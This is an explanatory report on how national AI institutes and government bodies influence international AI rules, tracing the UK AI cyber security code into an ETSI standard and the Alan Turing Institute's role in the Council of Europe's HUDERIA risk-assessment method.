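# How National AI Research Institutes Influence International AI Rules

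## National AI institutes and the international rules they work on

National AI institutes are bodies that a state funds, owns or directs and that research, measure or test artificial intelligence. Examples include Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. Since November 2023, the UK, the US and several other countries have also set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

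Besides their domestic work, national AI institutes help write international rules for AI. Their staff advise treaty negotiators, sit on the committees that draft technical standards, and publish testing methods that other governments can adopt. Hardly any institutes can make binding rules, so to shape a treaty or standard they have to persuade the people who vote on it, and who votes depends on the kind of rule.

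### Four kinds of institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a registered charity that five universities and a public research council founded in 2015 as the UK's national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017. Trustees, not ministers, govern it, but much of its money comes from government research grants, and the funder expects results. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for the taxpayer, after a period in which some critics wanted to close the institute. As a charity, it can still work for an international organisation without speaking for the British government.

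NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began in 1901 as a measurement laboratory, and it regulates almost nothing. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026) lists its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. The agency's best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, which is voluntary.

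NIST houses a smaller testing centre, the US counterpart of the safety institutes elsewhere. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry to develop voluntary standards. It also has an unusually explicit mandate for a research body to influence other countries' rules. Its duties include representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is the US government's new term for AI).

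The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate, or division, of a government department. It has no separate legal existence, so ministers can rename, redirect or move it without a change in the law. Its website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent, but the prime minister merged that department with the one for business and trade in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). In October, the minister for AI's statement to Parliament about the institute's work came from the Cabinet Office. In that statement, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and confirmed that they were testing the latest models.

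UK AISI is also well funded compared with its peers. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank the Centre for Future Generations, lists £100 million for UK AISI and $10 million for its US counterpart in 2024/25. The British government has since promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Other governments have mostly assigned the task to existing organisations. Japan's institute is part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, and in France a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory share the work.

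The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, belongs to the European Union rather than to any one state and has laboratories in several member states. The Commission proposes EU legislation and helps to enforce it, so it can act directly on advice from the JRC's scientists. A British or American institute has no comparable body to advise at the international level.

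Several of these bodies have changed their names, and older documents use the older ones.

| Body | Earlier names | Present name |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | National Bureau of Standards (1901) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (1988) |
| UK AISI | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023); Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
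| The US centre | US AI Safety Institute (announced November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (agreed May 2024, launched November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

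The safety institutes compare and coordinate their testing through the Network. The American centre has been renamed more than once, but its place in government has changed less. When it was first renamed, NIST (2025) announced that it would stay within the agency. Its latest name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

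### Treaties, technical standards and soft law

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Government delegations negotiate the text and decide when it is finished. Outside experts may attend, circulate papers and prepare early drafts, but they do not vote. The main example for AI is the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. A committee of state delegations negotiated the treaty, and the Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, adopted it in May 2024.

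Adopting the convention did not make it binding on anyone. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and then binds the parties that have ratified. A company in one of those countries will usually notice the treaty only through the national laws or practices that implement it.

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods, such as the steps an organisation should take to manage the risks of an AI system. Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts to draft the standards in working groups. Many of these experts work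 for companies, universities or institutes such as NIST.

Each country's national body then casts one vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries that take an active part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The American vote belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation. NIST's experts therefore have to persuade first the American companies and other interests that settle the national position, and then the other countries. Once published, a standard is voluntary unless a contract, a public buyer or a law requires it.

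Soft law, the loosest category, covers declarations, codes and guidance that states or companies accept without taking on a legal duty. It has no fixed procedure. For a summit declaration, the host government's officials typically circulate a draft, and the other governments negotiate until nobody objects. For guidance, one agency may handle the whole process. For example, NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the US centre's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Anyone may comment, but no foreign government or standards body has to approve the final text. Such guidance is the only kind of rule that an institute can write and issue by itself.

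The drawback of that freedom is that nothing happens when people disregard the result. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments and companies agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI development and deployment", meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. CFG noted that participants were to confirm the thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and thought this gave all the institutes a common deadline. The Paris summit's closing statement contained no thresholds, and no government broke any law by missing the deadline.

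### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A formally voluntary standard can become very hard to avoid when a law refers to it, as European Union laws routinely do. EU product laws generally state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies the same method to the systems it classifies as high-risk.

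The Act classifies a program that ranks job applicants, for example, as high-risk, so the program must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, among other requirements. The Act gives no figure for that level and no procedure for measuring it. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards associations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the missing detail, and their joint committee on AI began drafting it. The associations' members are again national standards bodies, but in these associations the votes of larger countries count for more.

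When a standard is ready, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference, in effect its number and title, in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives any system that conforms to the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements of the Act that the standard covers, unless they have grounds to show otherwise.

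The developer may still choose not to follow the standards, but it must then show by other means that its program satisfies the Act, which is likely to cost more and leaves it unsure whether a regulator will agree. For certain biometric systems, the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024 lets a developer assess its own system only if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor. Most firms will probably follow the standards, so the experts who wrote them have in practice decided much of what the law requires.

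In 2016, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over defective crushed stone on an Irish building site, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it and nobody has to use it. This makes the Commission's check on the text more important. The Commission can decline to publish a reference to a standard, and if it receives no adequate standard, it can issue "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

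The European bodies may also adopt an ISO or IEC standard as their own, so texts from outside Europe can become European standards. The JRC has analysed for the Commission how far existing international standards cover the AI Act's requirements. An American expert in a Geneva working group and a JRC scientist may therefore both affect the same European rule at different stages, though neither has a vote on it.

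Elsewhere, world trade law gives international standards weaker influence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The exception is wide, but a country that lost the vote on a standard in Geneva may still have to explain later why its regulations depart from it.

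### Safety institutes and the power to make rules

Safety institutes take part in almost none of these decisions. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the British, American and Japanese bodies and lists the lack of regulatory powers among their defining features. It counts standards as one of their three functions, alongside research and cooperation, but mostly in the modest sense of guidelines and testing protocols. CFG said more bluntly that the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it".

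UK AISI has a strong reputation but little formal power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models. The committee warned that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) makes the same point and adds that only legislation could change this. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the committee found that, as of November 2026, the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety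 of these models.

The exception is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an overview on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions. It also supervises the drafting of a code of practice for those companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act lets a company rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, so this soft law also has some legal weight. CFG concluded that a body with such powers was not a safety institute, and doubted that it could win companies' trust while also policing them.

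The other institutes can influence international rules only if other people act on their work. Suppose UK AISI finds that a common way of testing models is unreliable. That finding changes an ISO standard only if experts in the working group take it up and enough national bodies vote for the change. It reaches EU law only if European committees adopt the revised standard and the Commission accepts it. It would enter a treaty only if diplomats cared about the point. British MPs may soon give them a reason to, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. UK AISI could supply much of the science for such a convention, but governments would negotiate it and decide whether to ratify it.

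## What counts as influence on a rule

An institute has influenced a rule if the rule would have been different without the institute's work. The difference may be as small as one definition in an annex or as large as whether governments agree on a rule at all. Getting a standard published two years earlier also counts, since the standard then has two more years of effect. An institute can influence a rule in ways it dislikes, because other people can use its work for their own purposes.

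The definition is hard to meet because it compares the actual rule with a hypothetical one. Claims of influence therefore tend to rest on things that are easier to show.

An institute can take part in making a rule without influencing it. Its experts may sit on a committee for years, say little and lose the votes that matter to them. An institute may also write an early draft, as the Alan Turing Institute did for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But negotiators may rewrite such a draft, or the institute may only have recorded what its government had already decided.

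Agreement between countries' rules is the easiest thing to mistake for influence. Iyer (2024) reports in *From Safety to Innovation* that countries such as Japan modeled their AI guidelines on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This may well be right, but the American and Japanese texts would also resemble each other if both had drawn on the OECD's AI principles, which both governments endorsed in 2019. Showing influence requires finding something in the Japanese guidelines that came from NIST and that Japan would probably not have adopted otherwise.

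### Four tests

**Access to the drafting.** The institute's work must have reached the people writing the rule while they could still change it. Attendance lists, committee papers, consultation responses and contracts can show this if they are dated. Access also counts if a drafter read the institute's published method, even if nobody from the institute attended a meeting. Access shows only that the institute had an opportunity to influence the rule, but without it there is little point in looking for further evidence.

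Tracing the origin of a rule's text or method means finding the earliest dated appearance of the wording or procedure. Similarity alone does not show who copied whom, or whether both used a third source. Shared oddities are better evidence of borrowing than shared sensible choices, because two authors seldom make the same mistake independently.

Checking what survived into the adopted rule requires comparing the draft with the final text, provision by provision, and ideally with the versions in between. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a committee can turn a requirement into a recommendation by changing one word.

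Useful evidence of what would probably have happened without the institute includes rival drafts, earlier publications by other bodies, and interviews with people who wanted a different result. In the introduction to a journal issue on experts in international politics, Haas (1992) recommends identifying the credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, comparing countries and organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, and looking at policy before, during and after their involvement.

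The answer to this last test is always a judgement, and it can differ for different parts of the same rule. An institute may have determined a standard's wording but not its substance. Deletions are particularly hard to assess because the final text doesn't show them. If an institute persuades a committee to drop a bad clause, only minutes, comments or earlier drafts can show what happened.

### The British AI security code at ETSI

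A recent British case is unusually well documented. On 31 January 2025, the UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code on protecting AI systems from attack. Within a year it had become a European standard, with few changes to its requirements.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry, wrote the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority. The case shows how the tests work and how much a national text can influence international rules. Because neither body is a research institute, it is not evidence that national AI institutes have the same success.

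Access is easy to establish. The UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), a web page published with the code, announced that the ministry would submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a new standard. ETSI is one of the three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. A UK government press release (2025) named the receiving committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence. In a consultation between May and August 2024, 80% of respondents had endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

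In April 2025, ETSI issued *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In December, it published a revised version under the same title as a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

The text also clearly comes from the British code. When ETSI (2025) announced the specification, it counted 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones. The British code has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions, in the same order. Both ETSI documents also keep a sentence from the British code that no longer fits. They say they define "end-users" as a group because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on" developers and others, but neither ETSI document is a voluntary code.

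To test survival, the table compares some of the provisions and definitions.

| Subject | UK code, January 2025 | TS 104 223, April 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of security flaws | 6.4: developers and operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy" | 5.2.2-4: identical | 5.2.2-4: identical |
| Checking that a model is genuine | 8.1.2: developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they share | 5.2.4-1.2: identical | 5.2.4-1.2: identical |
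| Outside suppliers | 2.7: firms should ensure that a supplier follows "this Code of Practice" | 5.1.2-7: "the present document" | 5.1.2-7: as in April |
| Log of changes to a model's instructions | 8.3: developers "may" share it with operators and users | 5.2.4-3: "can" | 5.2.4-3: "can" |
| Transfer of a model to a new owner | 13.1: secure disposal "will protect AI security issues" | 5.5.1-1: "will protect AI against security issues" | 5.5.1-1: as in April |
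| Meaning of AI | Systems for "tasks typically requiring human intelligence" | An "engineered system that generates outputs" for objectives that humans define | As in April |
| Guides by other bodies | Signposts for the reader | Mostly "necessary for the application" of the document | Useful, but not required for conformance |

(A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the file.)

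All 72 provisions remained after both steps, and none changed from "shall" to "should" or the reverse. ETSI corrected a small error in 13.1 and applied its house rules on "may" and "can". It made more substantial changes to the material around the requirements. The committee replaced the British definition of AI with the one in an ISO and IEC standard, and it explained how the code's "developers" and "system operators" correspond to roles in the EU AI Act. It also widened "UK consumers" to "consumers". The April version listed company documents from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI among its necessary references, but the December version made every reference optional.

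The European Standard also has a higher formal status than the code. National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard, so companies that follow it do not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Even so, the UK, which left the EU in 2020, supplied nearly all the operative wording of a standard that EU members then had to adopt nationally.

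The fourth test gives a weaker result. ETSI had had a group working on AI security since 2019 and could well have produced a standard of this kind anyway. It would have had plenty of material to draw on, since the code and the standard cite guides from American, German and Australian agencies and the EU's cyber security agency, as well as NIST's AI RMF. The British press release also mentioned relevant standards that other organisations were developing. Some requirement to guard against data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data, would probably have appeared without the code.

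British influence on the subject may have begun before the code. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association, traces the standard to both the code and guidelines that the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, issued in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. Through those guidelines, the NCSC may have shaped what specialists in other countries expected before the ministry began writing, though it shared that work with CISA.

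The British authors appear to have determined the standard's wording, structure and allocation of duties, and they probably brought it forward. Their effect on its substance is much less certain. Rival proposals or detailed objections in the committee's records could change that assessment in either direction.

Anyone repeating the comparison should use the January 2025 version of the code, because the government has promised to update the code to mirror the ETSI standard. After that, the two texts will match even where ETSI made changes, and more of the British draft will seem to have survived than actually did.

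### Why participation indices measure presence

Nobody could do this much work for every rule and every country, so comparisons between countries use simpler facts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries on 130 yes-or-no items, grouped into 22 indicators. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the index in November 2026.

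One item is whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent. Others cover membership of specialist bodies such as the Network, participation in joint evaluations, and participating membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI. A researcher can check each of these against a public list without comparing a draft with an adopted rule, so they are relevant to the first test at most.

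The indicator for standard-setting illustrates the problem. Its grades run from D to A, with S above A, and about two-thirds of the 24 countries received an S or an A. For an S, a country needs national AI standards, participating membership of the international committee, a certification or testing scheme, recent work on its standards, and a published plan. Exact copies of international standards count as national standards, so a country could earn an S even if it only adopted other countries' texts and never proposed an amendment. On the item for national standards, Estonia would get the same credit for adopting EN 304 223 as Britain would for having drafted it.

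One item comes closer to measuring influence because it covers whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety benchmarks or datasets to evaluate models. Such use shows that someone abroad chose the country's work, but a company using a benchmark is much weaker evidence of influence than a rule requiring it. A country can also earn an A on the relevant indicator without any foreign use.

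Qiao and colleagues call their work an assessment of readiness and do not claim to measure influence. They publish no overall scores or rankings, and they warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing. A high grade for participation is not a sign that a country shapes the rules. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, one of the index's lead organisations, is itself the kind of body whose existence earns a country credit.

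### Four theories of expert influence

The tests can show whether an institute changed a rule, but not why it succeeded. Four theories offer different explanations and different predictions about which institutes will matter.

Haas, a political scientist, gave the name **epistemic communities** to networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. The term refers to the whole network rather than any one institute. Members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Such a network might consist of researchers in London, Washington and Singapore who all think that advanced models could help people make weapons, that tests can detect the danger, and that governments should require those tests.

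On this theory, such experts have the most influence when officials are uncertain, which is likely after a crisis or a failed policy, or when governments first regulate a subject. The experts define the problem and the plausible remedies, and their influence lasts if some of them take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits this influence. One study in the same journal issue, on the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters outside political conflict.

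If governments received the same expert consensus but adopted opposing rules that suited their existing interests, that would count against the theory. Haas acknowledges many examples of states reacting differently to the same agreed evidence, and cites research on how Britain and the United States assessed the cancer risk from two pesticides. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, also finds the literature unclear about which groups qualify as epistemic communities. Unless researchers settle membership before they look at the outcome, they can always find a community that agreed with the winning side. Cross also argues that these communities influence non-state bodies with the power to make decisions, a description that fits ISO and ETSI.

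**Boundary organisations.** David Guston's theory is about the institute itself. In the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), he describes organisations that work between science and politics and meet three criteria. They create opportunities to make things both sides can use, such as model research agreements; they involve people from both sides, along with professional mediators; and they answer separately to each side. One of the workshop's cases is the Health Effects Institute, which the US environmental regulator and the car industry jointly fund to study air pollution.

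Guston hypothesises that such organisations help useful knowledge pass between science and policy, and that they remain stable by satisfying both sides. An AI institute that answers to scientists as well as ministers should therefore have its work used more, and for longer, than one that answers to ministers alone. If rule-makers used the work of both kinds of institute equally often over many years, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The workshop aimed to see whether the idea was plausible, not to test it formally. One of Guston's own examples, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, fits the hypothesis poorly. It had earned a reputation for political neutrality, but Congress still abolished it in 1995, mainly to show restraint in spending.

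Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, questions whether expert knowledge and political order are separate enough for one to influence the other. Guston and colleagues summarise this idea, known as **co-production**, as "the simultaneous production of knowledge and social order". Suppose a government worries about dangerous capabilities in AI models and creates an institute to test for them. The institute's tests make those capabilities measurable, and lawmakers find it natural to regulate what they can measure. The new law then gives the institute more work and standing. In that case, there is no single answer to whether the institute shaped the law or the government shaped the institute.

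Co-production challenges the definition of influence given above, which treats the institute and the rule as separate. The clearest evidence against it would be an institute whose concepts were settled before policymakers took an interest and entered a rule unchanged, and whose methods, remit and funding stayed the same afterwards. Such cases are probably rare. But nearly every public body adapts to its sponsors to some degree, so the theory is easy to confirm and hard to refute.

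In their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli treat private standard-setting as a contest with winners and losers. A company whose product already meets a new technical standard gains, while its rivals must pay to redesign theirs. Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European firms about standards at ISO and IEC, and argued that Europeans had an advantage because their national bodies gathered domestic views early and presented a single position. The American system, with its many competing standards organisations, fitted the international bodies less well.

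On this account, the quality of an institute's science matters less than whether its text arrives early and is backed by a well-organised national body. The theory would look weak if committees regularly preferred late proposals from poorly organised countries because the evidence for them was better.

The ETSI case fits more than one of these theories. The NCSC, CISA and their partners had agreed on the main threats and remedies by 2023, much as Haas would expect of an epistemic community. The British government also arrived early with a finished text and a consultation that supported it, which is how Büthe and Mattli think standards contests are won. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a case in which the specialists agreed on one text and the better-organised country wanted another.

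## The Alan Turing Institute and the Council of Europe treaty

HUDERIA, the assessment method that accompanies the Framework Convention, grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute. States negotiated the treaty itself over the same years, partly in secret, and the institute's effect on that text is much harder to establish.

### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In September 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers created an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Member states made the decisions, but observer states such as the US and Japan also took part, as did companies, academics and campaign groups. A year later, the ministers proposed that CAHAI also examine "human rights impact assessments", according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page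 where the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) collects documents from the negotiations. Impact assessment, the basic idea of HUDERIA, was therefore on the committee's agenda before the institute wrote its proposal.

In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. Stoyanova's legal analysis of the successive drafts, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the study's three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

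The institute published a primer on the study's main concepts and principles in June 2021. That December, CAHAI released a list of possible elements for the treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, describes the list as building on both the study and the primer. But the primer explained ideas that CAHAI had already published, so this is weak evidence that the institute added anything of its own to the treaty.

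The institute had a more direct role in developing the impact assessment method. One of CAHAI's working groups had an outline of a model impact assessment and asked the institute to turn it into something usable. The institute submitted the resulting *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* in September 2021 and published it in 2022. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, supported the work with two grants. The framework was meant to help people comply with a binding treaty whose content others would decide.

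In 2022, a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence replaced CAHAI and began to negotiate the treaty. Pak's *Introducing the HUDERIA* (2024), a presentation by a legal adviser to the committee, records that the institute advised the secretariat on drafting HUDERIA during 2022 and 2023. It also records a decision that limited what this work could achieve. By January 2023, the committee had told the secretariat to divide the subject into three tiers:

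1. a general duty to manage risks and impacts, which became Article 16 of the treaty;
2. a separate method, binding on nobody, to guide states in carrying out that duty;
3. a more detailed model, also non-binding, to help people apply the method.

The institute's documented drafting work all belongs to the two voluntary tiers.

The treaty negotiations started slowly because the European Commission held them back until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. According to Hoxtell, they did not begin in earnest until spring 2023, and they ended in March 2024. In the panel transcript in Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025), Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, asked the audience to keep this "huge time pressure" in mind when judging the text. A treaty written so quickly was likely to remain general, leaving more to be explained in the method.

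Work on the method took longer. The secretariat invited committee members to try out the draft in June 2023. Seven states volunteered and five supplied AI systems, but the trial did not take place until June and July 2024, after ministers had adopted the treaty. The committee adopted the method on 28 November 2024 and postponed the model to 2025.

By its last meeting, in November 2025, the committee had finished only the part of the model that supports the first of HUDERIA's four parts. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains five sets of resources, lettered A, B, C, E and F because the committee considered a set D but left it out. It also lacks the resources on consulting affected people that the committee had planned for 2025. The published edition states that the Committee of Ministers "approved" the model in February 2026, but the formal decision, the Council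 of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of it.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Framework Convention does not yet bind anyone. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU's counts only towards the total.

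The EU also signed on behalf of its 27 members, and Finke does not expect them to ratify separately. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, which include the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Hoxtell thinks the treaty will probably enter into force eventually, but that the United States is "highly unlikely" to ratify it under President Trump.

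Until then, a new steering committee, CDNET, is promoting ratification and continuing the work on HUDERIA, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. CDNET was due to add guidance on roles and responsibilities to the model in 2026.

### How HUDERIA works

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four parts, and users may change their order or apply only some of them. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried the method on several companies' products, including a tool for automatically filling out doctors' reports. The example below uses that tool, but its details are hypothetical because the published account, Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice*, gives no results for individual products. Suppose the tool listens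 to a consultation and drafts an entry for the patient's file.

The first part is the context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The team writes down what the tool is for, what data it uses and who it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in three areas. The application context includes the sector and its laws, here medicine and patient confidentiality. Under design and development, the team might ask whether the training recordings included people with speech difficulties. Deployment covers how people will use the tool, such as whether a busy doctor will read the draft before signing it.

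From these factors the team works out what could go wrong. The tool might leave out a drug allergy, for example, or a leak might expose a diagnosis. The team rates each possible harm on four variables:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm would be;
- scope, which covers how many people it would affect and for how long;
- reversibility, or how far those people could be restored to their earlier situation;
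- probability.

HUDERIA has no formula for weighing the severity of a harm against the number of people it affects. An allergy missing from patient records might affect very few patients but kill one of them, while a wrong appointment date might inconvenience hundreds. To compare such harms, users can devise a numerical score, draw up a matrix or rely on judgement.

COBRA ends with triage, in which the team decides how much more assessment the system needs. If serious harm is very unlikely, the team can stop. The team also considers "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. For example, if a form with tick boxes produced equally good medical records, the hospital might not need the AI tool.

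The second part, the stakeholder engagement process, brings in people whom the system may affect. The team looks especially for those who face the greatest risk or have little say in the design, such as patients whose speech the tool often gets wrong. Team members also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice (positionality reflection). A group of healthy young engineers, for example, might not think of a stroke patient with slurred speech. The team then decides what it wants to learn, chooses a suitable way to consult people, and consults them.

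In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines how each harm it has already identified could happen. Interviews might have revealed that doctors approve drafts between appointments without reading them. A missing allergy would then be more likely to go unnoticed than the team first thought, and the team would have to revise its rating.

The last part is the mitigation plan, which lists possible responses in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The company could avoid the allergy problem by not letting the tool fill in that field, or mitigate it by making the doctor confirm the entry. If a mistake still got through, the hospital could correct the file, warn everyone who had received it, and compensate any patient it harmed. The plan also assigns responsibilities and sets out how to monitor the tool. The team should repeat the assessment when circumstances change,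 such as when the hospital starts using the tool in its emergency department.

### The Ukrainian pilot and the HUDERIA Academy

The pilot began with a national webinar in September 2024, two months before the committee adopted the method. The ministry gave each company a mentor with a legal focus to help with the assessment. Besides the medical tool, the products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app that uses computer vision, assistive technology for autism and trauma recovery, a career-planning service and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Some of these could clearly affect people's rights, which made them suitable for testing the method.

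Participants asked for a way to check compliance with the EU AI Act alongside HUDERIA, basic training in human rights, and more concrete examples of how to judge the severity of a risk for different groups. The organisers added a presentation on human rights during the pilot. The request for examples points to a weakness in the 2024 text. It defines severity but leaves users to weigh its components, so two companies could follow every step and reach different conclusions about the same harm.

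Neither author of the published account is disinterested. David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, co-wrote the method, and Sofia Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. They call the feedback "strikingly constructive", but they do not describe any change that a company made to its product or compare the participants with companies that did not use HUDERIA. Their account is reasonable evidence that companies can complete the process with a mentor's help, but not that the process prevents harm or that a small firm could manage it alone.

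The ministry kept using the method. In August 2025, it added HUDERIA to the expert help available in its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies can test their products. For an institute that wants its work used abroad, this is a more solid result than praise from participants, although a national programme is much weaker than an international obligation.

The Council of Europe launched the HUDERIA Academy, a training programme for officials and companies, in June 2025. Hoxtell reports that about 100 people from 30 countries took part. The institute helped run a separate session for companies, so its involvement continued after the committee had adopted the method. By then, other people were also promoting HUDERIA, including the head of Andorra's delegation, who presented it at the May 2025 panel where Finke discussed the treaty. According to Hoxtell, it was still unclear whether the Council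 of Europe would have the money to continue such training.

### What survived from the institute's proposal

The table compares the main parts of the institute's proposal with Pak's July 2024 description of the method and with the text the committee adopted that November.

| Subject | Institute's proposal, 2021 | Pak's description, July 2024 | Adopted method, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis | Included | Has a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood | Users may consider creating such a mechanism |
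| Stakeholder engagement | "Appropriate" engagement | "Essential" if the assessment is to reflect the views of rights-holders | A step that "can be considered" |
| Impact assessment | "Comprehensive" | Detailed evaluation of potential and actual impacts | The same aim, but perhaps only for certain systems |
| Mitigation | Included | A plan, with an account of the remedies open to people affected | A plan, with an outline of remedies "where appropriate" |
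| Review over time | Covers the whole life of a project | A separate fifth part, "iterative requirements" | Part of the mitigation plan, with principles that "could be considered" |
| Assurance | Part of the framework and of its title | Not a separate part | Not a separate part |

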